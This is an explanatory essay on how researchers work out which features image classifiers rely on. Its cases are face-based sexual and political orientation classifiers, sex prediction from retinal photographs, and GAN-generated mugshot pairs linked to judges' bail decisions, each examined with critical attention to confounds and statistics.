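Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell gave the most detailed alternative reading of the composites in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They pointed to eyeshadow on the straight woman, and to glasses that were clearly visible on the gay man, fainter on the lesbian and apparently absent from the straight composites. To find out whether the groups differ in habits such as wearing eyeshadow or glasses, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions through an online crowdsourcing service.

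The answers matched many of the visible differences:

- **Make-up.** Straight women wore make-up, and eyeshadow in particular, more often than lesbians did.
- **Glasses.** Gay men and women wore glasses more often and more often liked how they looked in them. Among women under 40, those attracted only to men wore contact lenses more, although both groups reported vision defects at about the same rate.
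- **Facial hair.** Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than other men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75% more likely among those under 31. Among men in their forties the difference disappeared, which would be odd if hormones before birth had caused it.
- **Skin tone.** Kosinski and Wang had suggested testosterone as a reason for the darker skin of their straight male composite. In the survey, men attracted only to women were 29% more likely to work outdoors and slightly more likely to say that their face was tanned.

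Camera angle could explain the differences in face shape. Photographing a face from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, which Kosinski and Wang called masculine traits. It also makes the nostrils more visible. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues observed that the nostrils are darker in the straight male composite than in the gay one, and darker in the lesbian composite than in the straight female one. They inferred that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above. The survey did not ask about camera angles, so the composites are the only evidence for this part of their argument.

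They also measured how well habits alone predict orientation. Suppose you compare one lesbian and one straight woman. If you guess that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and toss a coin if both or neither does, you will be right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, compared with the classifier's 71% on women's photographs. Height is a physical trait that differs between the groups, but guessing from it was right only 51% of the time, because few lesbians are unusually tall.

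The comparison shows that style carries enough information to match the classifier's result for women, but not that the classifier used that information, because the survey covered different people and recorded answers rather than images. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable figure for men, for whom the classifier scored 81%. Finding out which features the classifier relied on would require changing the make-up, glasses or angle in a photograph and scoring it again.

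### A replication with new photographs

Leuner attempted a small version of that test. He first collected 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from dating websites, this time from many countries, and rebuilt the classifier. With one photograph per person, it reached an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. A second model, given only the distances between facial landmarks, reached 0.62 and 0.72. His results confirm that photographs on dating sites carry information about orientation, but they reverse the original finding that men were easier to classify than women. Leuner suggests that straight transgender women in his data may have made the female groups easier to separate.

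He also shrank each photograph to a grid of five by five coloured squares, which removes the shape of every feature. A model trained on these grids still scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, about the same as the landmark model. Reducing the photograph to one square brought the result close to chance. Brightness and colour can therefore predict orientation without facial detail. Leuner saw brighter faces in his composites of straight women and gay men, and brighter, pinker lips on the straight women. He lists lighting, make-up, photo editing, image compression and biology as possible causes.

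The classifier could also gain accuracy by recognising a website's customs, such as how its users light or crop their portraits. All his photographs of straight people came from one general dating website. About 90% of the photographs of gay men that he downloaded, and 93% of those of gay women, came from two other sites that served only those groups.

To test the effect of altered appearance, Leuner used pairs of photographs that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves. The two photographs of each person differed in glasses, facial hair or make-up, and by more than 11 degrees in the vertical angle of the head. All three of his models gave both photographs of each person the same label. He calculated that this would happen by chance once in 512 times, and concluded that the models are invariant to such changes.

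Six photographs cannot support such a broad conclusion. The calculation treats a model's labels for two photographs of the same person as independent coin tosses, but the photographs show the same face and, as Leuner notes, have similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes. He also reports only whether the label changed, so his results would not show an effect if glasses had raised every score without changing any label.

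Two larger tests give better evidence against a simple version of the grooming explanation. Leuner selected men so that half of each group had facial hair, retrained the classifier, and got an AUC of 0.67, almost the same as before. Balancing the groups for glasses gave the same result. So the classifier can predict orientation in men without relying on either trait, but the original version may still have used one or both.

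Leuner's composites offer weak evidence that the classifier did use glasses. In his data, 20% of gay men and 20% of straight men wore eyewear, yet traces of glasses appear on the gay male composite. The overall rates of eyewear cannot explain this difference. The classifier may have raised its score for glasses, the high-scoring men with glasses may have shared some other trait, or the traces may be due to chance among the 150 photographs. Composites of extreme examples show the people the classifier scored highly, who may differ from gay men in general.

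Leuner measured correlations of up to 0.16 between head angle and sexual orientation, most of them statistically significant, although his summary states that the two are not correlated. He had also discarded photographs with large vertical or sideways angles before measuring, which reduces any correlation with those two angles. As he says, the narrower jaws of his gay male composites are consistent with both biology and a difference in camera angle.

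The replication also weakens the argument based on the outline of the face. Kosinski and Wang found that the outline alone, which they considered hard to change by grooming, predicted orientation with an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. In Leuner's data, the outline was among the least useful parts of the face, and the eyes were the most useful. His composites also lacked the shadow of the baseball cap. If stable anatomy were the main source of the signal, one would expect the same parts of the face to matter in both collections.

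### The authors' answer

Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people in their photographs differed in grooming, but they argue in a note last updated in 2022 that grooming is not the whole explanation. VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person across many pictures, so it should rely on features that stay fixed. Heat maps showed that the classifier relied on the face and not the background. The classifier worked about as well on Facebook photographs as on those from the dating site. Human judges did no better with the dating photographs than people in earlier studies had done with standardised portraits.

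The heat maps exclude most of the background, but not glasses, make-up or beards, which are on the face. Facebook users also choose their own pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people identified gay men from Facebook photographs with about 58% accuracy, which fell to 52% when the researchers used pictures posted by the men's friends. They also report tests by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, which showed that VGG-Face's output still contained information about expression and pose, although the network was trained on identity. One simple classifier using that output distinguished a smile from a neutral expression 92% of the time, and another picked out the faces turned to the right in 576 test images without a mistake.

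Kosinski and Wang count Leuner's dissertation and a 2022 paper by D. Wang as successful replications. The 2022 paper's title, *Presentation in self-posted facial images can expose sexual orientation*, points towards the critics' explanation. But Kosinski and Wang argue that the explanation matters less for privacy than for biology. People make many choices about style without thinking, and someone who wanted to hide their orientation might have to change much of how they live. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the privacy risk, but it doesn't support the hormone theory.

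### How unusual the top of the ranking is

One test in the original study shows how far the extreme examples differ from the rest. The researchers took 1,000 men with at least five photographs each, about 7% of them gay, roughly the share in the population, and ranked them by score. Nine of the top 10 were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and 47 of the top 100. The share therefore fell from 90% in the first 10 to 70% in the next 20 and about 34% in the next 70.

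| Position in ranking | Men | Gay men | Share who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11–30 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 31–100 | 70 | 24 | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 23 | 2.6% |

A composite of the ten highest-scoring men would consist almost entirely of gay men but would include only nine of the 70 gay men. Twenty-three of the 70 did not reach the top 100. Two-thirds of the men ranked 31 to 100 are straight, and a composite of the top ten would not show why they scored so highly.

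As with the constructed classifier, the extremes also exaggerate differences in any trait that correlates with the score. Suppose the scores of gay men and straight men follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. An AUC of 0.81 then means the two averages differ by about 1.24 times that standard deviation. If the collection contains equal numbers of gay and straight men, the average scores of the top and bottom 1% differ by about 6.1 times that standard deviation, nearly five times as much. A jaw that looks clearly narrower in a composite may therefore reflect a difference that would be hard to see between typical gay and straight men. Kosinski and Wang describe the differences as subtle and spread over many features.

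The classifier's 91% is an AUC, not the share of men it labels correctly. Critics have often compared it with the 93% accuracy of calling every man straight, but the two figures measure different things, and calling every man straight would identify no gay men. In the ranking test, the classifier's top 100 contained almost seven times as many gay men as a random 100 would. The other 53 men in the top 100 were straight, but the group had only 70 gay men, so any classifier's top 100 would have included at least 30 straight men.

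### Objections to the research

Such a classifier is dangerous because it can pick out a few people with high confidence. A government that persecutes gay people could act on only the highest-ranked people and ignore the classifier's errors lower in the ranking. Leuner notes that at least eight countries punish homosexual acts with death, and that believing a state can read orientation from photographs is enough to frighten people.

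Todorov called the implications of this kind of face reading "morally abhorrent" and warned that publicity might encourage repressive governments to try it, even if it did not work. Two American LGBTQ organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, dismissed the study as "junk science". Other critics linked it to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces, and to that practice's history of racism. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues objected to dividing people into gay and straight, and proposed at least adding a third category to the classifier for uncertain cases.

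Kosinski and Wang reply that companies and governments already had these tools, and that the people at risk deserved a warning. They say they built no new technology, used widely available software, and thought for a long time about whether to publish. They acknowledge that they excluded bisexual people and studied only white Americans. The warning does not depend on the hormone theory, so they could have given it without interpreting the composites biologically.

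### Faces and political orientation

Kosinski later applied similar methods to politics. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021), a classifier used photographs of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating website. Given one liberal and one conservative American from the dating site, it identified which was which 72% of the time. When both people were of the same age, gender and ethnicity, it was right 68% of the time. The study excluded about half of the dating site's users because they had called themselves centrist, chosen another label or said they did not know.

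Kosinski measured traits that people can name instead of building composites. Head angle alone predicted political orientation with an AUC of 0.58, facial expression with 0.57, and glasses or facial hair with 0.51 to 0.52. Together, these traits reached 0.59 among Facebook users, compared with 0.73 for the classifier on the same people. He concluded that the classifier used many other features, but accepted that better measurements of expression, pose and grooming might account for the whole result.

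In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (2023), Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen pointed out that nobody had yet used heat maps to find which parts of a photograph led a model to classify someone as left- or right-wing. They wanted this done partly to confirm that faces affected the classification at all.

In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2024), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang provided a heat map and removed many of the cues that had caused the earlier dispute. They photographed 591 people, mostly students, in identical black T-shirts, with no jewellery, make-up or facial hair. Participants tied back their hair, looked straight at the camera and kept a neutral expression. After adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity, the predictions correlated at 0.22 with participants' answers to a political questionnaire,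 which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, well below the earlier 0.72. The researchers suggest that the much smaller training sample and the stricter photographs could both have lowered the result.

To see how the faces differed, they took the 436 participants whom their assistants had labelled as white and averaged the faces of the most liberal quarter and the most conservative quarter, separately for men and women. Liberals had slightly smaller lower faces. The composites showed no other obvious difference, and separate measurements showed no difference in skin colour, eye colour or expression. Lower-face size had a correlation of only 0.14 with political orientation, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation. On its own it predicted orientation half as well as the model did, and adding it to the model did not improve the predictions.

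These composites also differ from those of the sexual-orientation study because Kosinski and colleagues sorted people by their questionnaire answers, not by the model's score. The faces therefore show how liberals and conservatives differ, whether or not the model uses those differences. With a correlation of 0.22, the two groups would be only about a fifth as far apart in the model's score as groups of the same size chosen by that score. The composites could therefore lack most of the differences between the faces the model scores highest and lowest. The heat map is closer to a test of the model, since the researchers covered one small square of every photograph at a time and recorded how the predictions changed. Covering the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, the corners of the mouth and the groove above the upper lip had the largest effects, while covering the background or hair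 had almost none.

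## Sex predicted from photographs of the retina

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, look much the same to eye doctors whether they come from men or women, while photographs of faces offer many visible traits to compare. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal photographs, one from each sex, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

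Neural networks do far better. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients. Their main interest was risk factors for heart disease, such as age and blood pressure, but the networks also predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means they would be right on 97% of pairs like those shown to the ophthalmologists. The AUC was the same for 12,026 British volunteers and for 999 American patients, most of whom had diabetes, although the training data came from the same two sources.

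Later papers sometimes quote the AUC of 0.97 as 97% accuracy. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 91% on single photographs.

Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, a kind of heat map, to find out which parts of the retina mattered. Ophthalmologists who didn't know what the network was predicting reviewed the maps for 100 random photographs. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, the bright oval where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the main blood vessels enter. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately, so the networks that reached 0.97 may have relied on something else.

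### From occlusion maps to vessel angles

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues used high-scoring photographs to look for the missing feature. They trained their own network on 70% of the photographs in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on another 10%, of which it classified 82.9% correctly. Their colleagues had already suggested many explanations, including the thickness of the optic nerve head and traces of mascara.

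Dieck and colleagues first moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. The resulting heat maps, called occlusion maps, are the kind that Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang later made for political orientation. The method works with any network because it needs only the outputs. However, it shows where a feature is without identifying it, and it can miss a feature that is spread across the whole photograph, such as overall colour, because most of the feature stays visible around the square.

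The area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs. The centre of the macula, the part of the retina responsible for sharp vision, stood out in about half. The researchers saw no structural difference there between men and women, so they considered the size, shape and position of the fovea, the small pit at the macula's centre. They drew boxes by hand around the fovea and the disc in 15,000 photographs and tried to separate the sexes using the boxes' areas, coordinates and distance from each other. The results for men and women largely overlapped.

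They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with a high score. They noticed the artery and vein that run from the disc towards the lower outer part of the retina. They measured the angle between these vessels and those running towards the lower inner part, and found that it was correlated with sex. Several other vessel angles were closely related to this one, so they chose the angle that people could judge most easily, between the upper and lower veins on the side nearest the nose. A narrow angle suggested a woman and a wide angle a man.

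A chance pattern is much less likely in hundreds of photographs than in the five or ten of a typical display. The occlusion maps also limited the search to one part of the retina. But Dieck and colleagues kept only correct predictions, so they were comparing men with women. The correlation between angle and sex does not show that the network uses the angle. Comparing the vessel angles of women with high and low scores would have been a better check.

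### Turner syndrome and an online quiz

Dieck and colleagues tested another possible feature more directly. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random. This might leave a patchwork of slightly different light-sensitive cells across the retina. Men, who have one X chromosome, would not have this patchwork, and neither would women with Turner syndrome who have only one X chromosome. If the network depended on the patchwork, it should classify many of these women's retinas as male.

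The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis. This natural experiment is close to the ideal test, which changes one trait at a time, but Turner syndrome also affects the body in other ways. With 36 photographs, the true rate could be between about 78% and 98%. The result therefore rules out the patchwork as the network's main feature, but the patchwork could still have a small effect.

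The researchers tested the vessel angle on people instead. In an online quiz, they taught participants the rule, gave them 50 practice photographs with the right answers, and then tested them on 50 more. About 200 people completed the quiz, including around 30 ophthalmologists, who did no better than the others. The average score was 54%, significantly better than chance but far below the network's 82.9%.

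The best participants scored about 70%, which could be luck rather than skill at applying the rule. If everyone had a 54% chance of getting each photograph right, three or four people out of 200 would reach 70% on a 50-question test.

Participants were 54% accurate and the network 82.9%, where chance is 50%, so participants are unlikely to have learned the network's main feature. They may have judged the angle badly, since the veins are sometimes hard to identify, or the angle may be a poor predictor of sex. To distinguish these explanations, software could measure the angle precisely and try to predict sex from it alone. Dieck and colleagues report that the angle's correlation with sex was significant, but not how accurate such a prediction would be.

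They also found no significant correlation between which photographs people classified confidently and correctly and which ones the network did. If both relied mainly on the angle, very narrow and very wide angles should have been easy for both. This is further, though not strong, evidence against the angle as the network's main feature, because people who score 54% are mostly guessing and their confidence means little. The researchers conclude that the network must use additional, unidentified features.

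### Features chosen from prior knowledge

Dieck and colleagues wrote their letter in response to a paper with the same title by Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020). Yamashita's team photographed one eye of each of 112 healthy volunteers and measured traits that eye specialists already knew how to describe, rather than examining a network. These traits included the shape of the disc, the angles and paths of the vessels, the colour of the retina around the disc, and tessellation, a pattern that appears when the deeper layer of blood vessels shows through the retina.

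A weighted combination of these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779. Women's optic discs tended to be more oval than men's, with a greener colour around them, and their vessels tended to be closer to the fovea. An earlier MRI study had described women's eyes as more elongated, which gave the researchers reason to expect a difference in the vessels.

Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita and colleagues tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for multiple tests, so a few of the differences they found may be false. They add that the measurements were chosen using clinical knowledge, so a network may not use them. The second objection matters more here, and it applies equally to the survey of make-up and glasses.

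Both studies found that vessel angles differ between the sexes, which is evidence that the difference is real. But Dieck and colleagues wrote their letter in response to Yamashita's paper and so knew its result, which makes the agreement less convincing. Unlike Yamashita's group, they found no difference in colour, probably because before training they had subtracted a blurred copy of each photograph from the original, which sharpened the vessels but evened out the colours. The network's predictions also changed considerably when they left this step out. Two networks trained for the same task can therefore rely on different features if their photographs are prepared differently.

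### Separate photographs for exploring and verifying

Delavari and colleagues used a more careful statistical procedure. They divided their photographs into three non-overlapping sets: one to train the network, one to explore possible differences and one to verify them.

The hypotheses came from heat maps and synthesised images, not from ranked examples. The heat maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea, in both sexes. To make the synthesised images, a program turned each real photograph into a generated pair, with one version altered to raise the network's score for "male" and the other to raise its score for "female". The male versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their discs had sharper edges. The disc faded in the female versions.

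From these images, the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses, for example that men's vessels have more branches or that the ring of retina around the disc is darker in men. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs and kept those that were significant at the 5% level. They then tested the remaining hypotheses on 400 new photographs, this time with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted hypotheses.

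The researchers report that nine hypotheses passed the first test, but their published results show ten below the threshold. They left one of the ten, the area covered by vessels in the macula, out of the second test. Five of the other nine passed the second test.

| Hypothesis | Cohen's *d*, 100 exploration photographs | Cohen's *d*, 400 verification photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel junctions in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
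| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in men, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage in men, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| More vessel coverage in men, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | No |
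| Larger vessel-free zone around the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | No |

Even the confirmed differences shrank, on average, to about a third of their original size. Some shrinkage is normal, because only differences that look large pass the test in a small sample. With 50 photographs from each sex, a difference needed a *d* of about 0.33 to pass. A true difference of 0.25 would pass only if chance exaggerated it enough, which would happen about a third of the time. The first test therefore probably also missed some real differences of this size. The difference in the number of branches fell from 1.07 to 0.27. Selection would usually cause a smaller drop, so the first 100 photographs may have been an unusual sample.

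The same design would work for an extreme-group comparison. A researcher could list every difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring photographs, test them all on a small new set, and then retest those that hold up on a larger one. This guards against chance patterns but not correlated traits.

The evidence for some of the five confirmed differences is weaker than it looks. The *p*-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible because each hypothesis named a direction in advance, but with two-sided tests the results for vessel length and the upper outer quarter would no longer be significant. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, the 400 photographs came from 297 patients. Treating two eyes of the same patient as independent makes the evidence look somewhat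 stronger than it is.

The synthesised images did not predict the anatomy very precisely either. They suggested thicker vessels in men, but in the verification photographs, vessels covered 14.5% of the retina in both sexes. Men had about 5% more branches and 2% more total vessel length.

### Teaching the differences to people

Delavari and colleagues then taught these differences to the 26 ophthalmologists from the opening test and to 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The training took about 15 minutes and included a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with the right answers. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists picked the man's retina in 65.9% of pairs and the people without experience in 66.2%.

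The 65.9% on pairs is better than the 54% in the earlier quiz, but choosing between two photographs is easier than classifying one. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, it corresponds to about 61% on single photographs.

The improvement is large, but the confirmed differences may not fully explain it. A difference with a *d* of 0.30 is enough to identify the man in only about 58% of pairs. Using all five differences together perfectly would give about 65% if they were independent, but they are not, since junctions, branches and length all describe the same vessels. The participants may therefore have learned other clues from the practice pairs, or judged the vessels better than the software measured them. A third group that practised with the right answers but was never told about the five differences would have shown how much the explanations helped.

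Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network, because people and the network performed about equally well. The network had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. But people and the network could be right equally often for different reasons. The researchers could have checked whether both made mistakes on the same photographs.

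### Whether the network uses the difference

The tests on the 400 photographs all compare men with women. None compares photographs that the network scored high with photographs it scored low. Yet in the earlier version of the paper, Delavari and colleagues state that the differences they found "represent those that are used by the CNN model" (the convolutional network), because the hypotheses came only from the network. This is a reasonable guess, since the program added vessel-like structures to raise the male score. But the program changed thousands of pixels at once, and people then described what they saw in words. For example, the network may have responded to the contrast of the added structures and not to the number of branches.

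A classifier with known inputs shows that a difference between the sexes can be misleading. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters and body* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) defines a fundus sex index, a score from 0 for the most masculine retina to 1 for the most feminine. A formula calculates it from 42 measurements of disc shape, vessel angles, the position of the fovea and colour at nine places. Among 1,653 people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima, men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, but their scores overlapped considerably.

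The index had a correlation of −0.40 with height, although height is not one of the 42 measurements. The correlation was 0.01 among men and −0.04 among women, so height was related to the index only because men are taller and have lower, more masculine scores. An extreme-group comparison would still find a difference in height, because the retinas with the lowest scores would belong mostly to men and those with the highest mostly to women. The difference could be up to 12.6 centimetres, the average difference between the sexes on the island.

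Ranking photographs within one sex removes correlated traits of this kind, but not all correlated traits. Eye length is not part of the formula either, but it correlated with the index at −0.12 among men and −0.13 among women, probably because longer eyes also have different vessel angles and colours. The comparison is still easy to make, because Delavari and colleagues have published their network's outputs with the sex labels and retinal measurements. Anyone could use these data to check whether women with more vessel branches get more masculine scores.

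The most direct test would be to edit the photographs. The ring around the disc is a good candidate, because software can darken it slightly without changing the vessels. Changing a vessel angle realistically is harder, because the vessels would have to move across the whole retina.

### What the known traits leave unexplained

Other evidence suggests that networks use more than the shape of the disc and vessels. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network with a Google tool that requires no programming. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on UK Biobank photographs. It was right on 77% of photographs that two specialists had rejected because the disc, macula or vessels were not clearly visible. Part of the signal therefore remains when details are hard to see, as one would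 expect if the network used differences in colour or brightness.

On photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the same network predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of eyes with foveal disease. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the fovea matters to the prediction. Foveal disease changes the fovea more than other regions, so comparing the two groups is somewhat like an occlusion test, but the diseased eyes also differ in other ways from the mostly healthy eyes in the training data.

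Dieck and colleagues had ruled out the position and size of the fovea, but not its colour or thickness. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) reports that women have thinner maculas than men after adjusting for eye length, while the density of blood flow there does not differ significantly. An ordinary photograph does not measure thickness, but thickness might affect how the macula reflects light. Someone would still have to show that a network's score varies with thickness.

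The macula also stood out in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), a study of people with retinal damage caused by diabetes. The researchers chose 2,967 photographs so that men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, severity of the disease and blood sugar, which made it harder for the networks to predict sex from those traits. Their two networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women with the disease may be more prone to macular swelling and men to abnormal vessel growth. They present this as a hypothesis because the maps show regions, not the damage within them. They also showed maps only for correctly classified photographs.

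Researchers have also begun to treat differences in the score as meaningful. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) found that women on Kumejima with high blood pressure had a more feminine index than other women (0.68 compared with 0.63), as did women with diabetes (0.74 compared with 0.64). They found no such difference in men. Only 27 women had diabetes, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. When they analysed sex, age, smoking and both diseases together, only sex was significantly related to the index. The link with disease therefore still needs to be tested on new photographs, as Delavari and colleagues did with the nine differences they found in their first 100 photographs, four of which disappeared in the next 400.

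## Mugshots, judges and generated pairs of faces

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used generated pairs of faces to find which features of a defendant's face are associated with a judge's decision to jail them. In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. They trained a network to predict the judge's decision, rather than the defendant's behavior, from the mugshot alone.

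### How much of the decision the face predicts

The data cover 51,751 arrests between 2017 and early 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Judges detained about 23% of the defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained the network on 22,696 cases and tested it on 9,604 cases involving other people. They left another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the paper, and their main findings also held in those cases.

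The network had an AUC of 0.625. A larger model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face's share of the predictable signal is (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5), or about 45%. Measured by *R*², the share of the variation in decisions that a model explains, the face's share is about 27%. But a mugshot also shows gender and approximate age, which the other records contain, so removing the mugshots would probably reduce the larger model's performance by less than these percentages.

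Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of the network's ranking, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then checked whether the network's predictions merely reflected traits already known to influence people. They paid online workers to rate the mugshots for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other workers looked at two mugshots and guessed which defendant the judge had detained. These guesses should reflect anything that people can recognise in a face, even if they cannot name it.

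The ratings and guesses, together with gender, age and race, explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's scores. Gender alone explained 19.5%. When the researchers predicted the judges' decisions from the score and all these traits, the weight on the score fell only from 0.70 to 0.62. Most of the signal in the score therefore came from something other than these traits.

Judges may use the face because it helps them recognise risky defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan doubt this is the whole explanation, because the score predicted new arrests too weakly. However, they could observe new arrests only among defendants whom judges had released.

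### Why real faces are hard to compare

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that comparing the mugshots with the highest and lowest scores would produce many false leads, because any two real faces differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to detention.

They illustrate this with faces described by a list of yes-or-no traits, only one of which affects the decision. Two random faces differ in half of the traits on average. With 40 traits, a detained defendant and a released one would differ in about 20, so someone who compared only that pair would have about 19 wrong explanations to choose from.

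Seeing more pairs gives an observer only limited help in finding the traits behind a decision. If one trait fully determined the decision, an observer could discard every trait that didn't differ in the same direction in every pair, and after four pairs usually only the true trait would remain. Judges' decisions are much less predictable, so this rule would also discard the traits they rely on. Ranking faces by the network's score removes the judges' inconsistency, but many traits contribute to the score, and two faces can score equally high for different reasons.

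The workers who guessed from pairs of real mugshots picked the detained defendant only 51.4% of the time, even with feedback after every pair. The two defendants in each pair had the same gender and race and were close in age.

### Making and describing the pairs

If a program changes a photograph's pixels directly to raise the score, the result soon stops looking like a face. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore first trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the mugshots to generate faces. A GAN consists of two competing networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. As both networks improve, the generated faces become more realistic.

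To make a pair, a program starts from a random list of numbers and calculates which small change to them would raise the predicted risk most. It makes the change, generates the new face and repeats this hundreds of times. Making changes in the opposite direction lowers the predicted risk. Every image along the way should still look like a mugshot, because the program changes the numbers fed to the generator rather than the pixels. In one example, the predicted risk rose from 13% to 41%.

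Ludwig and Mullainathan relied on agreement between strangers to interpret the pairs, rather than interpreting them themselves. They compare the images to Rorschach inkblots, in which people may see whatever they already have in mind. They first tried this method on age, a trait that everyone recognises. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

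Fifty-four people then each saw 50 pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention risk. For each pair, they guessed which version had the higher predicted risk, learned the right answer and earned money if they were correct. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs.

This is a clear improvement on the 51.4% for real mugshots, but the two tasks differed in difficulty. With real mugshots, the right answer was the judge's decision, and the network's scores would pick it in only 62.5% of random pairs, probably fewer when both people have the same gender. With generated pairs, the right answer was the version the network scored higher, so its scores would always pick it. A fairer comparison would use real mugshots from the top and bottom of the network's ranking.

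### Grooming and facial fullness

After viewing the pairs, participants described the differences in their own words, and three research assistants sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of participants mentioned how well groomed the person looked. A well-groomed face was associated with a lower predicted risk.

As a test of this on real photographs, 343 other people rated 32,881 mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Two ratings of the same face correlated at only 0.14, but the test photographs had about 11 ratings each, and averaging them removes much of the disagreement. The table lists the share of the variation in the network's scores that different traits explain.

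| Traits | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Grooming | 2.5% |
| Gender | 19.5% |
| Gender and grooming | 22.5% |
| Gender, all other known traits and human guesses | 22.3% |
| All of the above and grooming | 23.6% |

Adding grooming to gender explains about as much additional variation as adding all the other known traits and the human guesses combined. More than three-quarters of the variation is still unexplained, although some of that may be noise that has nothing to do with judges.

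To find a second trait, Ludwig and Mullainathan had to hold grooming constant. They matched each detained defendant with a released one whose grooming and skin tone were similar, trained a new network on these matched cases and generated new pairs from it. This time, participants described faces that were wider, rounder or puffier, a trait the researchers call "heavy-faced". Fuller faces had a lower predicted risk. Some of the new pairs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

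Both traits also predicted judges' detention decisions. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between those with the fullest and thinnest faces. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either link. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that the two traits were merely proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty.

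Grooming correlates with the network's score, as the horizon did in the constructed boat classifier, but the ratings do not show that grooming alone changes the score. "Well-groomed" also covers several visible changes. Participants often used the words "shaved", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy", so the network may have responded to facial hair rather than tidiness.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested these traits more directly in a laboratory experiment on people. Participants acted as judges and saw a criminal record next to a mugshot that a program had randomly altered in grooming or facial fullness. They detained the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants more often. Running the network on the same altered mugshots would show how much its score depends on each trait.

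### StylEx and separate attributes

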